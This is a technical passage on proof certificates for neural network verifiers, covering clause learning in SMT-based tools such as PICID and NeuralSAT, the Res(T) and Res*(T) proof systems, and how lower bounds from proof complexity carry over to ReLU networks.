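Suppose a verifier has fixed the phases of twelve neurons when it finds a contradiction, but the Farkas vector depends on only two of them: neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive. If a splitting tree splits on the other ten neurons first, these two phases can occur together in up to 2^10 = 1,024 branches, and each branch needs its own leaf. An SMT solver instead learns the clause "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active". This prevents the SAT solver from choosing both phases again, so the certificate contains the Farkas vector only once.

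The SAT solver combines clauses by resolution, which derives "C or D" from "C or p" and "D or not p", where C and D are any clauses. A resolution proof that a set of clauses is contradictory ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A tree-like proof uses each derived clause as a premise at most once, so it must derive a clause again to reuse it. As *Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008) summarises, the DPLL solving procedure without learning is equivalent to tree-like resolution, while DPLL with learning is equivalent, under a slight generalisation, to general resolution, which is more powerful.

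In the example above, the verifier could also have avoided the repetition by splitting on neurons 3 and 7 first. Learning matters most when no splitting order avoids such repetition. A certificate with learned clauses must keep every clause that a later step uses, even if the solver deletes clauses to save memory.

### Two proof systems for SMT solvers

The proof systems Res(T) and Res*(T) describe what SMT solvers can prove. Their lines are clauses whose literals are statements of the theory T or negations of such statements. For neural networks, T is linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and a typical literal is x_1 − x_2 ≤ 3. Both systems allow two kinds of step:

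- **Resolution**, as above.
- **Theory lemmas.** A proof may add any clause that is true in T. In Res(T), every literal of the lemma must already occur in the query. Res*(T) drops this restriction.

Res*(T) simulates Res(T), since it allows every step that Res(T) does. Each system also corresponds to an idealised solver that makes the best possible choice at every step, including which literal to branch on, when to restart and which lemma to learn. This solver and Res(T) simulate each other if its theory solver uses only literals from the query, and the same holds for Res*(T) if the theory solver may introduce new literals.

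The strength of both systems depends on the theory. With linear arithmetic, Res(T) simulates R(lin), which applies resolution to linear equations. Res(T) therefore has polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes). With the theory of equality and uninterpreted functions, where functions are only required to give equal results for equal arguments, Res*(T) relies on new literals to simulate Frege systems, the formal version of textbook logic.

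MCSAT, an SMT method that performs well on nonlinear arithmetic, differs from CDCL(T) in that it guesses values for the real variables as well as for the Boolean ones. In *On the proof complexity of MCSAT*, Kremer, Ábrahám and Ganesh (2021) asked whether its success comes from a fundamental advantage over CDCL(T) or only from better heuristics. They proved that MCSAT and Res*(T) simulate each other, so MCSAT and CDCL(T) with new literals are equally strong as proof systems. MCSAT needs only |C| + |D| + 5 steps to resolve two clauses, where C and D are the clauses without the literal being resolved on and |C| is the number of literals in C. It needs |C| + 3 steps to learn a lemma C.

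These results count a theory lemma as one step, however hard it is to check. Kremer and colleagues warn that for nonlinear arithmetic this way of counting can hide an enormous amount of work, and that a real MCSAT solver may have to exclude exponentially many regions to obtain one lemma. Linear arithmetic avoids this problem because every lemma can include a Farkas vector that the checker confirms quickly.

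### Clauses about phases don't help the paired network

In the paired network, let d_i = x_i − a_i + b_i as before, with a_i = ReLU(x_i) and b_i = ReLU(−x_i). A violation is an input where the d_i sum to at least 1/2. Suppose first that clauses may contain only phases, and that the Farkas vector for each lemma may use the phases in that lemma and the triangle relaxation of every other neuron.

Each of the 2^n corners of the input cube determines all the phases. For example, at a corner with x_i = 1, a_i is active and b_i is inactive. Resolution derives only what follows from the lemmas, so it can reach the empty clause only if no choice of phases satisfies every lemma. Each corner's phases must therefore violate at least one lemma.

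No lemma can exclude two corners. As with splitting trees, the case closed by such a lemma would also contain their midpoint, where the triangles allow a violation, so no Farkas vector could exist. The proof therefore needs at least 2^n lemmas, one for each corner. Clause learning prevents a solver from proving the same lemma repeatedly, but these lemmas are all different.

A solver can do slightly better if it uses the output condition to tighten its bounds. When only x_1 is still free, the triangles allow a total of 1/2 only at x_1 = 0. The solver can then fix x_1 at 0, which forces both of that input's neurons to output 0, so one lemma can exclude two corners. But when two inputs are free, either one can take any value between −1 and 1 while the other produces the 1/2 that the triangles wrongly allow, so the bounds do not improve. Such a solver still needs at least 2^(n−1) lemmas.

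The lower bound of 2^n also holds for Res(T), where lemmas can use all the inequalities in the query. In the usual encoding, a_i satisfies a_i ≥ 0, a_i ≥ x_i and the clause "a_i ≤ 0 or a_i ≤ x_i", and b_i satisfies the same constraints with −x_i in place of x_i. The query can also include the triangle's upper line. If two corners differ in x_i, then a_i ≤ x_i is true and a_i ≤ 0 is false at the corner with x_i = 1, and these truth values are swapped at the corner with x_i = −1. The truth values of the two upper bounds on b_i are also swapped between the corners. A lemma that excludes both corners could use only inequalities that are true at both, so its only upper bound on b_i would be the triangle's, which allows 1/2 at the midpoint.

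### One new literal per pair is enough

Res*(T) can introduce the literal d_i ≤ 0, the cut from the previous section, which does not occur in the query. The name d_i is only an abbreviation, so this literal is a linear inequality in the existing variables. The two cases that proved the cut become two lemmas, if we treat the query's fixed linear constraints as part of the theory:

- "b_i is inactive or d_i ≤ 0"
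- "b_i is active or d_i ≤ 0"

Resolving these two clauses gives d_i ≤ 0. One more lemma rules out all n inequalities d_i ≤ 0 holding together in a violation, because a violation requires the d_i to sum to at least 1/2. Resolving this lemma with the n clauses d_i ≤ 0 takes n more steps and leaves the empty clause. The whole proof has 2n + 1 lemmas and 2n resolution steps. With the usual encoding, the paired network therefore gives an exponential separation between Res(T) and Res*(T) for linear arithmetic.

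A splitting tree that may split on whether d_i ≤ 0 is just as short, so the proof does not need clause learning either. In the case d_1 > 0, a split on b_1 gives two contradictory leaves. The case d_1 ≤ 0 continues with d_2, and so on. After n such steps, all the d_i are at most 0 and the last case is also contradictory. The tree has 2n + 1 leaves and uses no fact twice. The saving comes entirely from the new literal, which lets the proof handle the pairs one at a time.

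Res*(T) simulates any list of cuts. Each leaf in the proof of a cut becomes a theory lemma, each split becomes a resolution step, and the cut becomes a new literal.

Letting a solver introduce new facts makes the search harder, because there are infinitely many linear inequalities and almost all of them are useless. Res*(T) assumes an idealised solver that always introduces the right one. A real solver needs a rule for choosing them, and phases are an obvious default because there are only two per neuron.

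### How PICID learns clauses

The 2026 revision of *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* presents PICID, a verifier that learns clauses and produces proofs in a standard SMT format. It connects the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, the arithmetic solver, through the IPASIR-UP interface. CaDiCaL sends Marabou its phase assignments and signals when it backtracks, so that Marabou can restore its earlier bounds. Marabou sends back phases that follow from its bounds and, when CaDiCaL requests it, a clause that explains why they follow.

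When Marabou finds a contradiction, the simplest clause to learn is the negation of all current decisions. This trivial clause excludes only the case that has just failed, whereas a clause that leaves out irrelevant decisions excludes more. PICID finds such a clause by reading the Farkas vector. It goes through the variables in the combined equation and, for each one, looks up where the bound that the contradiction uses came from:

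- If the bound belongs to the original query, it adds nothing to the clause.
- If the bound came from a phase decision, PICID adds the negation of that decision.
- If Marabou derived the bound from a ReLU constraint, PICID marks this derivation as necessary and repeats the procedure on the derivation's own Farkas vector.

An example of the third kind is deriving b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5 for a neuron f = ReLU(b). Farkas vectors cannot express this step, so Marabou records it separately. Before the recursion, PICID also tries to reduce the number of derivations that the contradiction depends on.

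A small network from Isac and colleagues shows the effect. It has two inputs between 1 and 2 and three neurons:

f_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), f_2 = ReLU(−2f_1), f_3 = ReLU(b_3) with b_3 = f_1, and y = f_2 + 2f_3

A violation is an output y of at most −1. Suppose the solver has decided that neurons 2 and 3 are both inactive. The Farkas vector multiplies f_1 − b_3 = 0 by −1 and f_2 + 2f_3 − y = 0 by −2, which gives

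−f_1 + b_3 − 2f_2 − 4f_3 + 2y = 0

The left side is at most −2, because f_1, f_2 and f_3 are never negative, b_3 ≤ 0 and y ≤ −1. Only the bound b_3 ≤ 0 came from a decision, which was that neuron 3 is inactive. The learned clause is therefore "neuron 3 is active", while the trivial clause would be "neuron 2 is active or neuron 3 is active".

The learned clause depends on which Farkas vector the arithmetic solver finds. Multiplying only the last equation by −1 gives −f_2 − 2f_3 + y = 0, but the left side is at most −1. This contradiction uses no decision, so the learned clause is empty and proves the whole query unsatisfiable. Two correct Farkas vectors for the same case can therefore lead to certificates of different lengths.

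In the 2025 version, Isac and colleagues compared several ways of learning clauses on 2,340 queries about a robot navigation system, 214 of which had no violation. On those 214, Marabou averaged 8.29 seconds without clause learning, 3.18 seconds with trivial clauses, and 3.09 seconds with clauses from Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for a minimal contradictory set of constraints. Clauses from Farkas vectors gave the largest improvement. But all the versions with clause learning also used restarts and VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that prefers variables from recent conflicts. Since even trivial clauses cut the time by more than half, part of the gain probably comes from these two techniques rather than the clauses' content.

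PICID's learned clauses involve only phases, so the lower bound for the paired network applies to them. Even with its bound tightening, PICID would need at least 2^(n−1) clauses.

### Writing the proof in Alethe

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a general format for SMT proofs, and an independent program called Carcara checks them. Marabou's own proof trees used a format specific to Marabou. Translating these trees into Alethe takes some work, because Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic requires a multiplier for every inequality, while Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations and leaves the checker to choose the bounds.

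The missing multipliers follow from the combined equation. If a variable x has a positive coefficient c, the translation adds c times the inequality u − x ≥ 0, where u is its upper bound. If c is negative, it adds −c times x − l ≥ 0, where l is the lower bound. In the example above, this means adding

f_1 + (0 − b_3) + 2f_2 + 4f_3 + 2(−1 − y)

to the left side. All the variables cancel and leave −2, although a sum of zero and nonnegative terms cannot be negative. The proof gains at most one multiplier per variable, so its length remains polynomial.

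ReLU derivations need more steps. Let aux = f − b, which is 0 when the neuron is active. To show that b ≥ 1 implies aux ≤ 0, the Alethe proof goes through the following steps:

1. The neuron is active or inactive.
2. If it is inactive, then b ≤ 0.
3. If it is active, then aux ≤ 0.
4. b ≤ 0 and b ≥ 1 cannot both hold.
5. Since b ≥ 1, resolution removes the inactive case and leaves aux ≤ 0.

The proof needs the first three steps only once per neuron. The Alethe encoding describes the two phases with an exclusive "or", which is false when b = 0 because both phases then hold. The derivation is still sound in that case because it uses only the weaker statement that at least one phase holds.

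Alethe clauses can contain any linear inequality, so the format can express the short proof for the paired network. PICID's search uses a weaker part of the format and would not find this proof, because it does not introduce literals such as d_i ≤ 0 into its learned clauses.

### Solved queries, checking times and failures

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou on four benchmarks: ACAS Xu, Cersyve (neural networks for control), SafeNLP (text classifiers) and MNIST_FC (fully connected digit classifiers). The table covers queries for which the solvers reported no violation. Times are averages over the queries that all the methods solved, and arrows point from Marabou's value to PICID's.

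| Benchmark (all queries) | Reported safe | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) | PICID proofs: valid / with holes / invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 84 → 98 | 646.60 → 255.69 | 565.95 → 172.89 | 97 / 1 / 0 |
| Cersyve (20) | 8 → 9 | 252.75 → 90.44 | 271.77 → 79.58 | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| SafeNLP (1,080) | 204 → 249 | 115.47 → 19.05 | 231.97 → 50.18 | 203 / 0 / 0 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | 166 → 212 | 336.10 → 57.60 | 36.66 → 9.31 | 204 / 0 / 0 |

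The evaluation gives no proof sizes, but checking times fell by factors of 3.3 to 4.6 on the same queries, which suggests that the proofs were considerably shorter. Checking is still slow. On SafeNLP, Carcara took more than twice as long to check a proof as PICID took to find it.

Clause learning helped less when a violation existed. On MNIST_FC, PICID found 30 violations to Marabou's 37 and took almost twice as long on average.

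Carcara completed 514 checks of PICID's proofs and found 510 valid, or 99.2%. Isac and colleagues report a share above 99.9%, which does not match these counts. Carcara ran out of time or memory on the other 54 of the 568 safe answers, nearly all of them on SafeNLP, so it confirmed proofs for about 90% of all safe answers.

The failures are the best argument for producing certificates. A hole is a proof step without a justification. Both solvers leave one when they detect that rounding errors have made a step unreliable. On one Cersyve query, PICID reported that no violation existed although Marabou had found one, and the holes in PICID's proof marked the cases that it might have solved incorrectly. The run in the table also produced one invalid proof, which Carcara rejected, and a parallel version of PICID produced two.

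The parallel version, in which several workers solve parts of a query at the same time, further reduced the average solving time on ACAS Xu from 255.69 to 147.24 seconds, but raised the checking time from 172.89 to 329.31 seconds. Checking also took longer on the other three benchmarks. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because the workers do not share clauses, so the combined proof can repeat similar derivations. If so, the parallel proofs contain some of the repetition that clause learning removes from trees.

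General SMT solvers are not a practical alternative. The solver cvc5 can also produce proofs, but it solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

### NeuralSAT and the work left to the checker

NeuralSAT, presented in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), is the verifier closest to PICID. It combines clause learning and restarts with an abstraction-based theory solver, which computes bounds for a relaxation of the network. In the 2025 experiments with clause learning in Marabou, Isac and colleagues report that their solver outperformed optimised verifiers on properties that specify the phases of chosen neurons. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster than PICID in general, but technical problems prevented them from generating and checking NeuralSAT's proofs.

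NeuralSAT and PICID also divide the work between certificate and checker differently. NeuralSAT's proofs are less detailed, and its checker calls a mixed integer programming solver repeatedly to check them. This makes certificates shorter, but the checker is no longer a small program that only adds up inequalities. It may also take exponential time, since mixed integer programming is NP-hard, whereas the general definition of a proof system requires a polynomial-time checker. Comparing the two tools' certificate sizes would be misleading unless the comparison included the checker's work, because a checker with a strong enough solver could verify the network from an empty certificate.

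### Reusing clauses for other queries

A learned clause can also remain valid for a different query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* considers series of queries about the same network in which later queries have smaller input regions or stricter output conditions. A combination of phases that is impossible in an earlier query is therefore also impossible in the later ones. The reverse does not hold, so a verifier can pass clauses only from less restrictive queries to more restrictive ones.

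A certificate for the smaller query can also reuse the stored Farkas vectors unchanged. Each vector proves that the largest value of some combination is below zero, and tighter bounds can only lower that value. A series of certificates can therefore share one copy of each lemma's proof.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* tests the reuse of learned clauses in a search for the largest change to an image that a network tolerates. The search tries different sizes of change and narrows the range after each answer. The verifier tries a smaller change only after it finds a violation at a larger one or runs out of time, so it inherits clauses only from queries it could not prove safe. On MNIST, reuse reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. For a spacecraft docking controller,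 where the verifier splits the input region whenever a query takes too long, reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

However, the searches rarely used the stored clauses. The MNIST searches recorded 107.4 clauses on average, but inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase only 8.2 times per search. A third task looks for a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. There, an average of 92.1 clauses were stored, inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase 2.3 times, and the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. One likely reason for the limited use is that a clause listing many phase decisions applies only when nearly the same combination comes up again. Clauses from Farkas vectors, as in PICID, could apply more often because they leave out decisions that the contradiction does not use.

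## What proof complexity proves, and what carries over to neural networks

Researchers in proof complexity compared splitting, clause learning and cuts on Boolean formulas long before anyone applied these methods to neural networks. They proved exponential lower bounds that hold whatever heuristics a solver uses. The paired network separates phase splitting from lists of cuts, but it is a single family with an unusually simple structure. Translating formulas into networks gives many more families and shows where the results for formulas stop applying.

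### Five proof systems for formulas

Some of the proof systems below work with inequalities instead of clauses. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1, and every variable lies between 0 and 1. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when these inequalities have no whole-number solution.

- **Tree-like resolution** corresponds to trees that split on one variable at a time.
- **Resolution** can also reuse derived clauses.
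- **Cutting planes** derives inequalities with integer coefficients by adding nonnegative multiples of earlier ones. If a whole number d divides every coefficient on the left of ax ≤ b, a proof may also divide by d and round the right side down.
- **Stabbing planes** builds a tree. Each inner node chooses an integer vector a and an integer b, and splits into the cases ax ≤ b − 1 and ax ≥ b. The slab between them contains no whole-number point. A Farkas vector closes each leaf.
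- **Branch-and-cut** builds a tree in which a node either splits or adds a cut, as commercial integer programming solvers do. Its strength depends on which splits and cuts the format permits.

Each of the first four systems simulates the ones listed before it. *Stabbing Planes* (Beame, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) introduced the fourth system and proved that it simulates cutting planes. When a cutting planes proof derives ax ≤ b by rounding, a stabbing planes proof can split into the cases ax ≤ b and ax ≥ b + 1. The second case is immediately contradictory, and the proof continues in the first with the new inequality available. The cutting planes proof becomes one long path with a closed leaf at each step.

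Stabbing planes is also equivalent to a form of branch-and-cut that allows both the same general splits and split cuts, which are inequalities that hold on both sides of such a split. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) point this out in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*.

Tree-like resolution is exponentially weaker than resolution. The standard examples are pebbling formulas, which are built from directed graphs without cycles. Each vertex has two variables. The clauses require at least one of them to be true at every source, and at every vertex whose predecessors each have a true variable, but both to be false at the sink. Resolution derives one clause per vertex, working from the sources to the sink. Tree-like resolution has to derive a vertex's clause again every time a later step uses it. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved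 that for suitable graphs with n vertices, tree-like resolution needs a number of steps exponential in n / log n.

### Counting pigeons

Pigeonhole formulas, with n + 1 pigeons and n holes, separate resolution from cutting planes. Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many clauses to refute them, and Beame and colleagues cite them as a known hard case for SAT solvers with clause learning. The inequalities have a fractional solution that puts 1/n of each pigeon in each hole, so a Farkas vector cannot refute them without rounding or splitting.

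Cutting planes refutes them by counting. Fix a hole, and let x_i be 1 if pigeon i sits in it. The formula gives x_i + x_j ≤ 1 for every pair. Suppose the proof has already derived x_1 + … + x_m ≤ 1. Take this inequality m − 1 times, and add x_i + x_{m+1} ≤ 1 for each i from 1 to m. The sum is

m(x_1 + … + x_{m+1}) ≤ 2m − 1

Dividing by m leaves 2 − 1/m on the right, which rounds down to 1. The inequality now covers one more pigeon, and n − 1 such steps extend it from two pigeons to all n + 1. Adding the resulting inequalities for all n holes shows that the pigeons take up at most n places, but each pigeon needs at least one place, so they need at least n + 1. The proof uses n(n − 1) roundings, which is 90 for ten holes.

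### Tseitin formulas and an open simulation

A Tseitin formula is built from a graph whose vertices are each labeled 0 or 1. Each edge has a variable that records whether the edge is chosen, and the number of chosen edges at a vertex must be even if its label is 0 and odd if its label is 1. If the labels add up to an odd number, the formula is unsatisfiable, because each chosen edge is counted at two vertices and the total must be even. These formulas are hard for many proof systems, including sum-of-squares, and researchers long conjectured that cutting-planes proofs of their unsatisfiability need exponential size.

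Stabbing planes refutes them by repeatedly halving the graph:

1. Divide the vertices into two halves and branch on the number of chosen edges between them.
2. In each half, this number must have the same parity as the sum of the labels, because edges inside the half count twice. The two label sums have different parities, so one half is contradictory whatever the number is.
3. Divide the contradictory half again, branch on the number of chosen edges that leave each part, and continue until a single vertex remains.

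There are about log n rounds, and each branch has at most one more outcome than there are edges. If every vertex has a bounded number of edges, the tree has size n^O(log n). This growth is called quasi-polynomial and lies between polynomial and exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, while 2^n is about 10^301.

In *On the Complexity of Branching Proofs*, Dadush and Tiwari (2020) disproved the conjecture by turning this tree into a cutting planes proof of about the same length. Their method needs nodes that branch on every possible value of some sum ax. It starts with the largest value b and refutes the slice ax = b using the subtree for that value. Because the slice is a face of the current region, a classical lemma extends each cut for the slice to a cut for the whole region. Once the slice is empty, rounding gives ax ≤ b − 1, and the method moves on to the next value.

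Whether cutting planes simulates stabbing planes in general appears to be open. Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (2021) that a stabbing planes proof of size s with coefficients of at most c can be translated into a cutting planes proof of size s(cn)^(log s). This size is quasi-polynomial if s and c are. Dadush and Tiwari showed that coefficients never need more than polynomially many digits, but numbers of that length can be exponentially large, in which case the translation is useless. *Split Cuts in Fixed Integer Dimensions* (2026) summarizes known simulations and lists no stronger result.

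### Branching and cutting in integer programming

Integer programming has simpler examples of large trees. Jeroslow's problem asks for 0-1 values that satisfy 2(x_1 + … + x_n) = n, where n is odd. As long as a case has fixed at most (n − 1)/2 variables, the others can take fractional values that bring the total to n/2. Every leaf is therefore at least (n + 1)/2 splits below the root, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For n = 101, this is more than 2 × 10^15. One rounding step can replace the tree, because the sum is a whole number and must be at most (n − 1)/2, which contradicts the required total of n/2. Large trees also occur beyond hand-picked equations, since Chvátal showed in 1980 that almost all knapsack problems of a certain random kind need exponentially large trees.

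Splitting on a few variables at a time doesn't help much. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2021) proves that if each split involves at most s variables, a slight variant of Jeroslow's problem still needs a tree of size about 2^(n/2s).

An earlier paper with the same main title, by Basu, Conforti and colleagues (2020), compared branching and cutting when both may use only splits on single variables. For linear 0-1 problems, a proof that uses only cuts never needs more steps than a branching proof, and it can need exponentially fewer. In their example, one may choose vertices from m separate triangles as long as no two are adjacent. The inequalities allow all three vertices of a triangle to equal 1/2, for a total of 3/2 instead of 1. One cut per triangle, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1, corrects this, while every branching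 proof has size at least 2^(m+1) − 2 because the numbers of cases for independent triangles multiply, as they do for the independent parts of the paired network.

The advantage of cuts disappears if variables can take values other than 0 and 1. Basu and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem that branching solves in a constant number of steps, while cuts from splits on single variables never finish. Neither method is always better, and combining them can make proofs smaller. In their 2021 paper, they construct problems where branch-and-cut needs only polynomial-size proofs, while rounding cuts alone and variable splits alone both need exponential size.

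Cuts also have to be accurate. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) weakens the triangle cuts slightly, to x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1 + ε. With exact cuts the problem closes at the root, but with the weakened ones the smallest tree has 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. The paired network is less sensitive because its true output is 1/2 away from a violation. If a verifier has only the approximate cuts d_i ≤ ε, where d_i = x_i − a_i + b_i as before, adding them still closes the query when ε is below 1/(2n). But with ε = 0.1, five unsettled pairs are enough for a relaxed output of 1/2. Each leaf of a phase tree must then settle at least n − 4 pairs, so the tree needs at least 2^(n−4) leaves. Approximate methods such as PRIMA could therefore lose most of their benefit on networks with many independent parts.

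### Lower bounds for cuts and general splits

The lower bounds for stronger systems use interpolation, which turns a short proof into a small circuit. The usual example combines two claims about the same graph: its vertices can be coloured with k − 1 colours so that adjacent vertices have different colours, and it contains k vertices that are all adjacent to each other. A short proof that at least one of these claims is false for every graph yields a small circuit that takes a graph as input and identifies a claim that is false for it.

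These circuits are monotone, so increasing a gate's inputs never decreases its output. Pudlák proved that monotone circuits for this task must be very large, so cutting planes proofs must be long too. Dash proved similar lower bounds for lift-and-project cuts, which hold in both cases of a split on one variable, and later for split cuts.

Gläser and Pfetsch proved a comparable bound for splits on arbitrary sums in 2023. The hard examples that Dadush and Tiwari gave for such splits in 2020 either had exponentially many inequalities or needed continuous variables. Gläser and Pfetsch showed that a stabbing planes tree of size s yields a monotone circuit whose size is at most quasi-polynomial in s and the length of the problem. For one graph problem with an encoding of length L, every tree therefore needs size at least about 2^(L^(1/12)). They also proved that most random formulas with clauses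 of length about log n, and enough clauses to be unsatisfiable, need trees of exponential size.

Newer results concern formulas that express the false claim that a random graph contains k mutually adjacent vertices. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026) proves that cutting planes needs exponentially long refutations when the formula writes vertex names in binary. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) proves a superpolynomial lower bound on refutation length for tree-like cutting planes with the ordinary encoding.

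### Turning a formula into a network

No published theorem appears to separate proof systems for network verifiers by certificate length. Papers on cuts for verifiers, such as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, judge them by experiment. But the one-layer network that showed verification to be NP-hard can carry the lower bounds over. Its neurons are

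u_i = ReLU(1/2 − x_i), v_i = ReLU(x_i − 1/2), c_j = ReLU(1 − s_j)

where s_j is again the sum of the literals in clause j. The output adds all u_i and v_i and subtracts all c_j, and a violation is an output of at least n/2. The construction works for clauses of any length.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at most n/2 − 1, so the query's difficulty does not come from rounding errors. The bound follows from rounding each x_i to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and letting δ be the total distance moved. The terms u_i + v_i add up to n/2 − δ. The rounded point violates some clause j, whose literals add up to at most δ at the original point. The neuron for that clause therefore subtracts at least 1 − δ, which leaves an output of at most (n/2 − δ) − (1 − δ) = n/2 − 1.

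**The relaxation at the root.** The upper sides of the triangles are u_i ≤ (1 − x_i)/2 and v_i ≤ x_i/2, so u_i + v_i can equal 1/2 for every x_i, not only for 0 and 1. A relaxed violation requires all these sums to equal 1/2 and every c_j to be 0, which means s_j ≥ 1 for every clause. These are exactly the inequalities that translate the formula, with fractional values allowed.

A phase split on either v_i or u_i sets the Boolean variable x_i. Suppose the split is on v_i. If v_i is active, then v_i = x_i − 1/2, and the upper bound on u_i gives u_i + v_i ≤ x_i/2, which reaches 1/2 only at x_i = 1. If v_i is inactive, the sum is at most (1 − x_i)/2, which reaches 1/2 only at x_i = 0. Splitting the input range of x_i at any point strictly between 0 and 1 has the same effect if the verifier updates its bounds.

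Splitting on a clause neuron c_j never helps. Its inactive case adds the inequality s_j ≥ 1, which every relaxed violation already satisfies, so we can replace the split with the subtree below that case.

Unit propagation looks for a clause in which all literals but one are false, sets the remaining literal to true, and repeats. Dadush and Tiwari note that the linear program at a leaf has no solution exactly when this process runs into a conflict. If it stops without a conflict, every clause that is not yet true has at least two free literals, so setting all free variables to 1/2 satisfies the inequalities.

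Phase trees for the network and tree-like resolution proofs of the formula therefore have the same size up to a polynomial factor. Any other 0-1 problem can replace the formula, with one neuron ReLU(b − ax) for each inequality ax ≥ b. Jeroslow's problem with n = 101 gives a network with 204 hidden neurons, and every phase tree for it has at least 2^51 leaves.

### Which lower bounds survive

The stronger kinds of certificate have counterparts too.

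| Certificate for the formula's network | Matching system for formulas | Family with a superpolynomial lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of phase splits or input boxes | Tree-like resolution | Pebbling, pigeonhole |
| Learned clauses about phases | Resolution | Pigeonhole |
| Lists of cuts, each proved by one phase split | Lift-and-project cuts | Colouring against clique |
| Trees that split on whole-number sums of phases | Stabbing planes | Colouring against clique, random formulas |
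| Learned clauses about any linear inequalities | Resolution on inequalities | None without further limits |

Each lemma in the second row is a clause that excludes a partial assignment on which unit propagation finds a conflict. Resolution can derive the same clause in polynomially many steps, so Haken's bound holds for verifiers that learn clauses about phases and close cases with the triangle relaxation. A verifier can also solve more linear programs to tighten the bounds on its neurons. For this network, that amounts to trying both values of a variable, which resolution can also reproduce in polynomially many steps.

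Lists of cuts have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle even without a rounding rule. The proof extends x_1 + … + x_m ≤ 1 to one more pigeon by splitting on x_{m+1}. If x_{m+1} is 0, the new inequality follows from the old one. If it is 1, the pair inequalities force all the other variables to be 0. The pigeonhole network therefore separates lists of cuts from learned clauses about phases, as the paired network does.

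The bound for lists of cuts in the third row holds because every relaxed violation has u_i = (1 − x_i)/2, v_i = x_i/2 and c_j = 0, so every linear constraint on the neurons is equivalent to one on the variables of the formula. For the fourth row, the phase indicator of v_i also equals x_i in every relaxed violation, even when both are fractions, so a split on a sum of phases is a stabbing planes split on the formula.

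The results from proof complexity do not carry over to the last row, which covers the kind of proof that Res*(T) permits. Fleming and colleagues cite exponential lower bounds for resolution on inequalities, but these apply only to proofs that limit the number of inequalities in a clause, limit the size of the coefficients, or have the form of a tree.

A short proof carries over only if the certificate format allows the steps the proof uses. The quasi-polynomial proof of a Tseitin formula becomes a certificate for its network if the verifier can branch on how many neurons in a group are active. The verifiers in the earlier sections branch on the phase of a single neuron or on a single input, so their trees cannot express this proof.

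### Sums of phases do not help the paired network

One integer programming result applies to the paired network almost unchanged. Let q_i again be the indicator of b_i, relaxed to values between 0 and 1. As before, d_i is at most the smaller of q_i and 1 − q_i, and the point x_i = 0 attains this limit. A relaxed violation with given indicators therefore exists exactly when the smaller values add up to at least 1/2. Equivalently, every set S of pairs must satisfy

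(sum of q_i over S) + (sum of 1 − q_i outside S) ≥ 1/2

There are 2^n such inequalities, and each excludes exactly one combination of phases.

Dadush and Tiwari studied the same system with 1 on the right and proved that every branching proof needs at least 2^n/n nodes, even if it splits on arbitrary integer sums. Their argument works here too. The network has 2n unstable neurons and hence 2n indicators. A contradiction at a leaf needs at most 2n + 1 inequalities, and at least one of them comes from a split, so each leaf uses at most 2n inequalities from the list. A tree with fewer than 2^n/(2n) leaves would therefore leave some inequality in the list unused, and it would still refute the system if that inequality were removed. But the system would then have a solution, namely the combination of phases that the inequality had excluded, so the tree must have at least 2^n/(2n) leaves.

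For n = 30, a tree that splits on sums of phases therefore still needs about 18 million leaves, assuming it keeps the bounds from the root. Rounding cuts that involve only phases are no better, since a stabbing planes tree can simulate each one with a single split. Dadush and Tiwari's example also has a version with continuous variables that can be refuted with n split cuts. For the paired network, the corresponding cuts are the n inequalities d_i ≤ 0.

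### Encoded formulas and trained networks

The translated networks differ from trained ones in ways that affect certificate size. Their input region is the whole cube, so every neuron that represents a variable is unstable, whereas a robustness query usually covers a small box in which many neurons have a fixed phase. The translation also uses one input per variable. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, it could express only formulas with five variables, which have 32 assignments, so no exponential lower bound could arise.

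Even the results on random formulas apply to a distribution that there is no reason to expect from training. In the tests of splitting rules on CIFAR-10 networks, the typical query needed few branches. The lower bounds rule out a guarantee that a format has short certificates for all safe queries, but they can't be used to predict the certificate size for a particular trained network.

### New proofs from autumn 2026

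AI systems produced several results in proof complexity in the autumn of 2026. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) worked with Claude and GPT models on resolution over parities, a proof system in which each line is a disjunction of statements that certain sums are even or odd. His theorem is about the pigeonhole formula with hole numbers written in binary. With n = 2^ℓ holes and ℓ at least 32, every refutation needs more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines. For the smallest case, about 4.3 billion holes, this is e^128, or roughly 10^55. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the main results. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) calls Braun's bound the first superpolynomial lower bound for resolution over parities, and proves a bound for random formulas.

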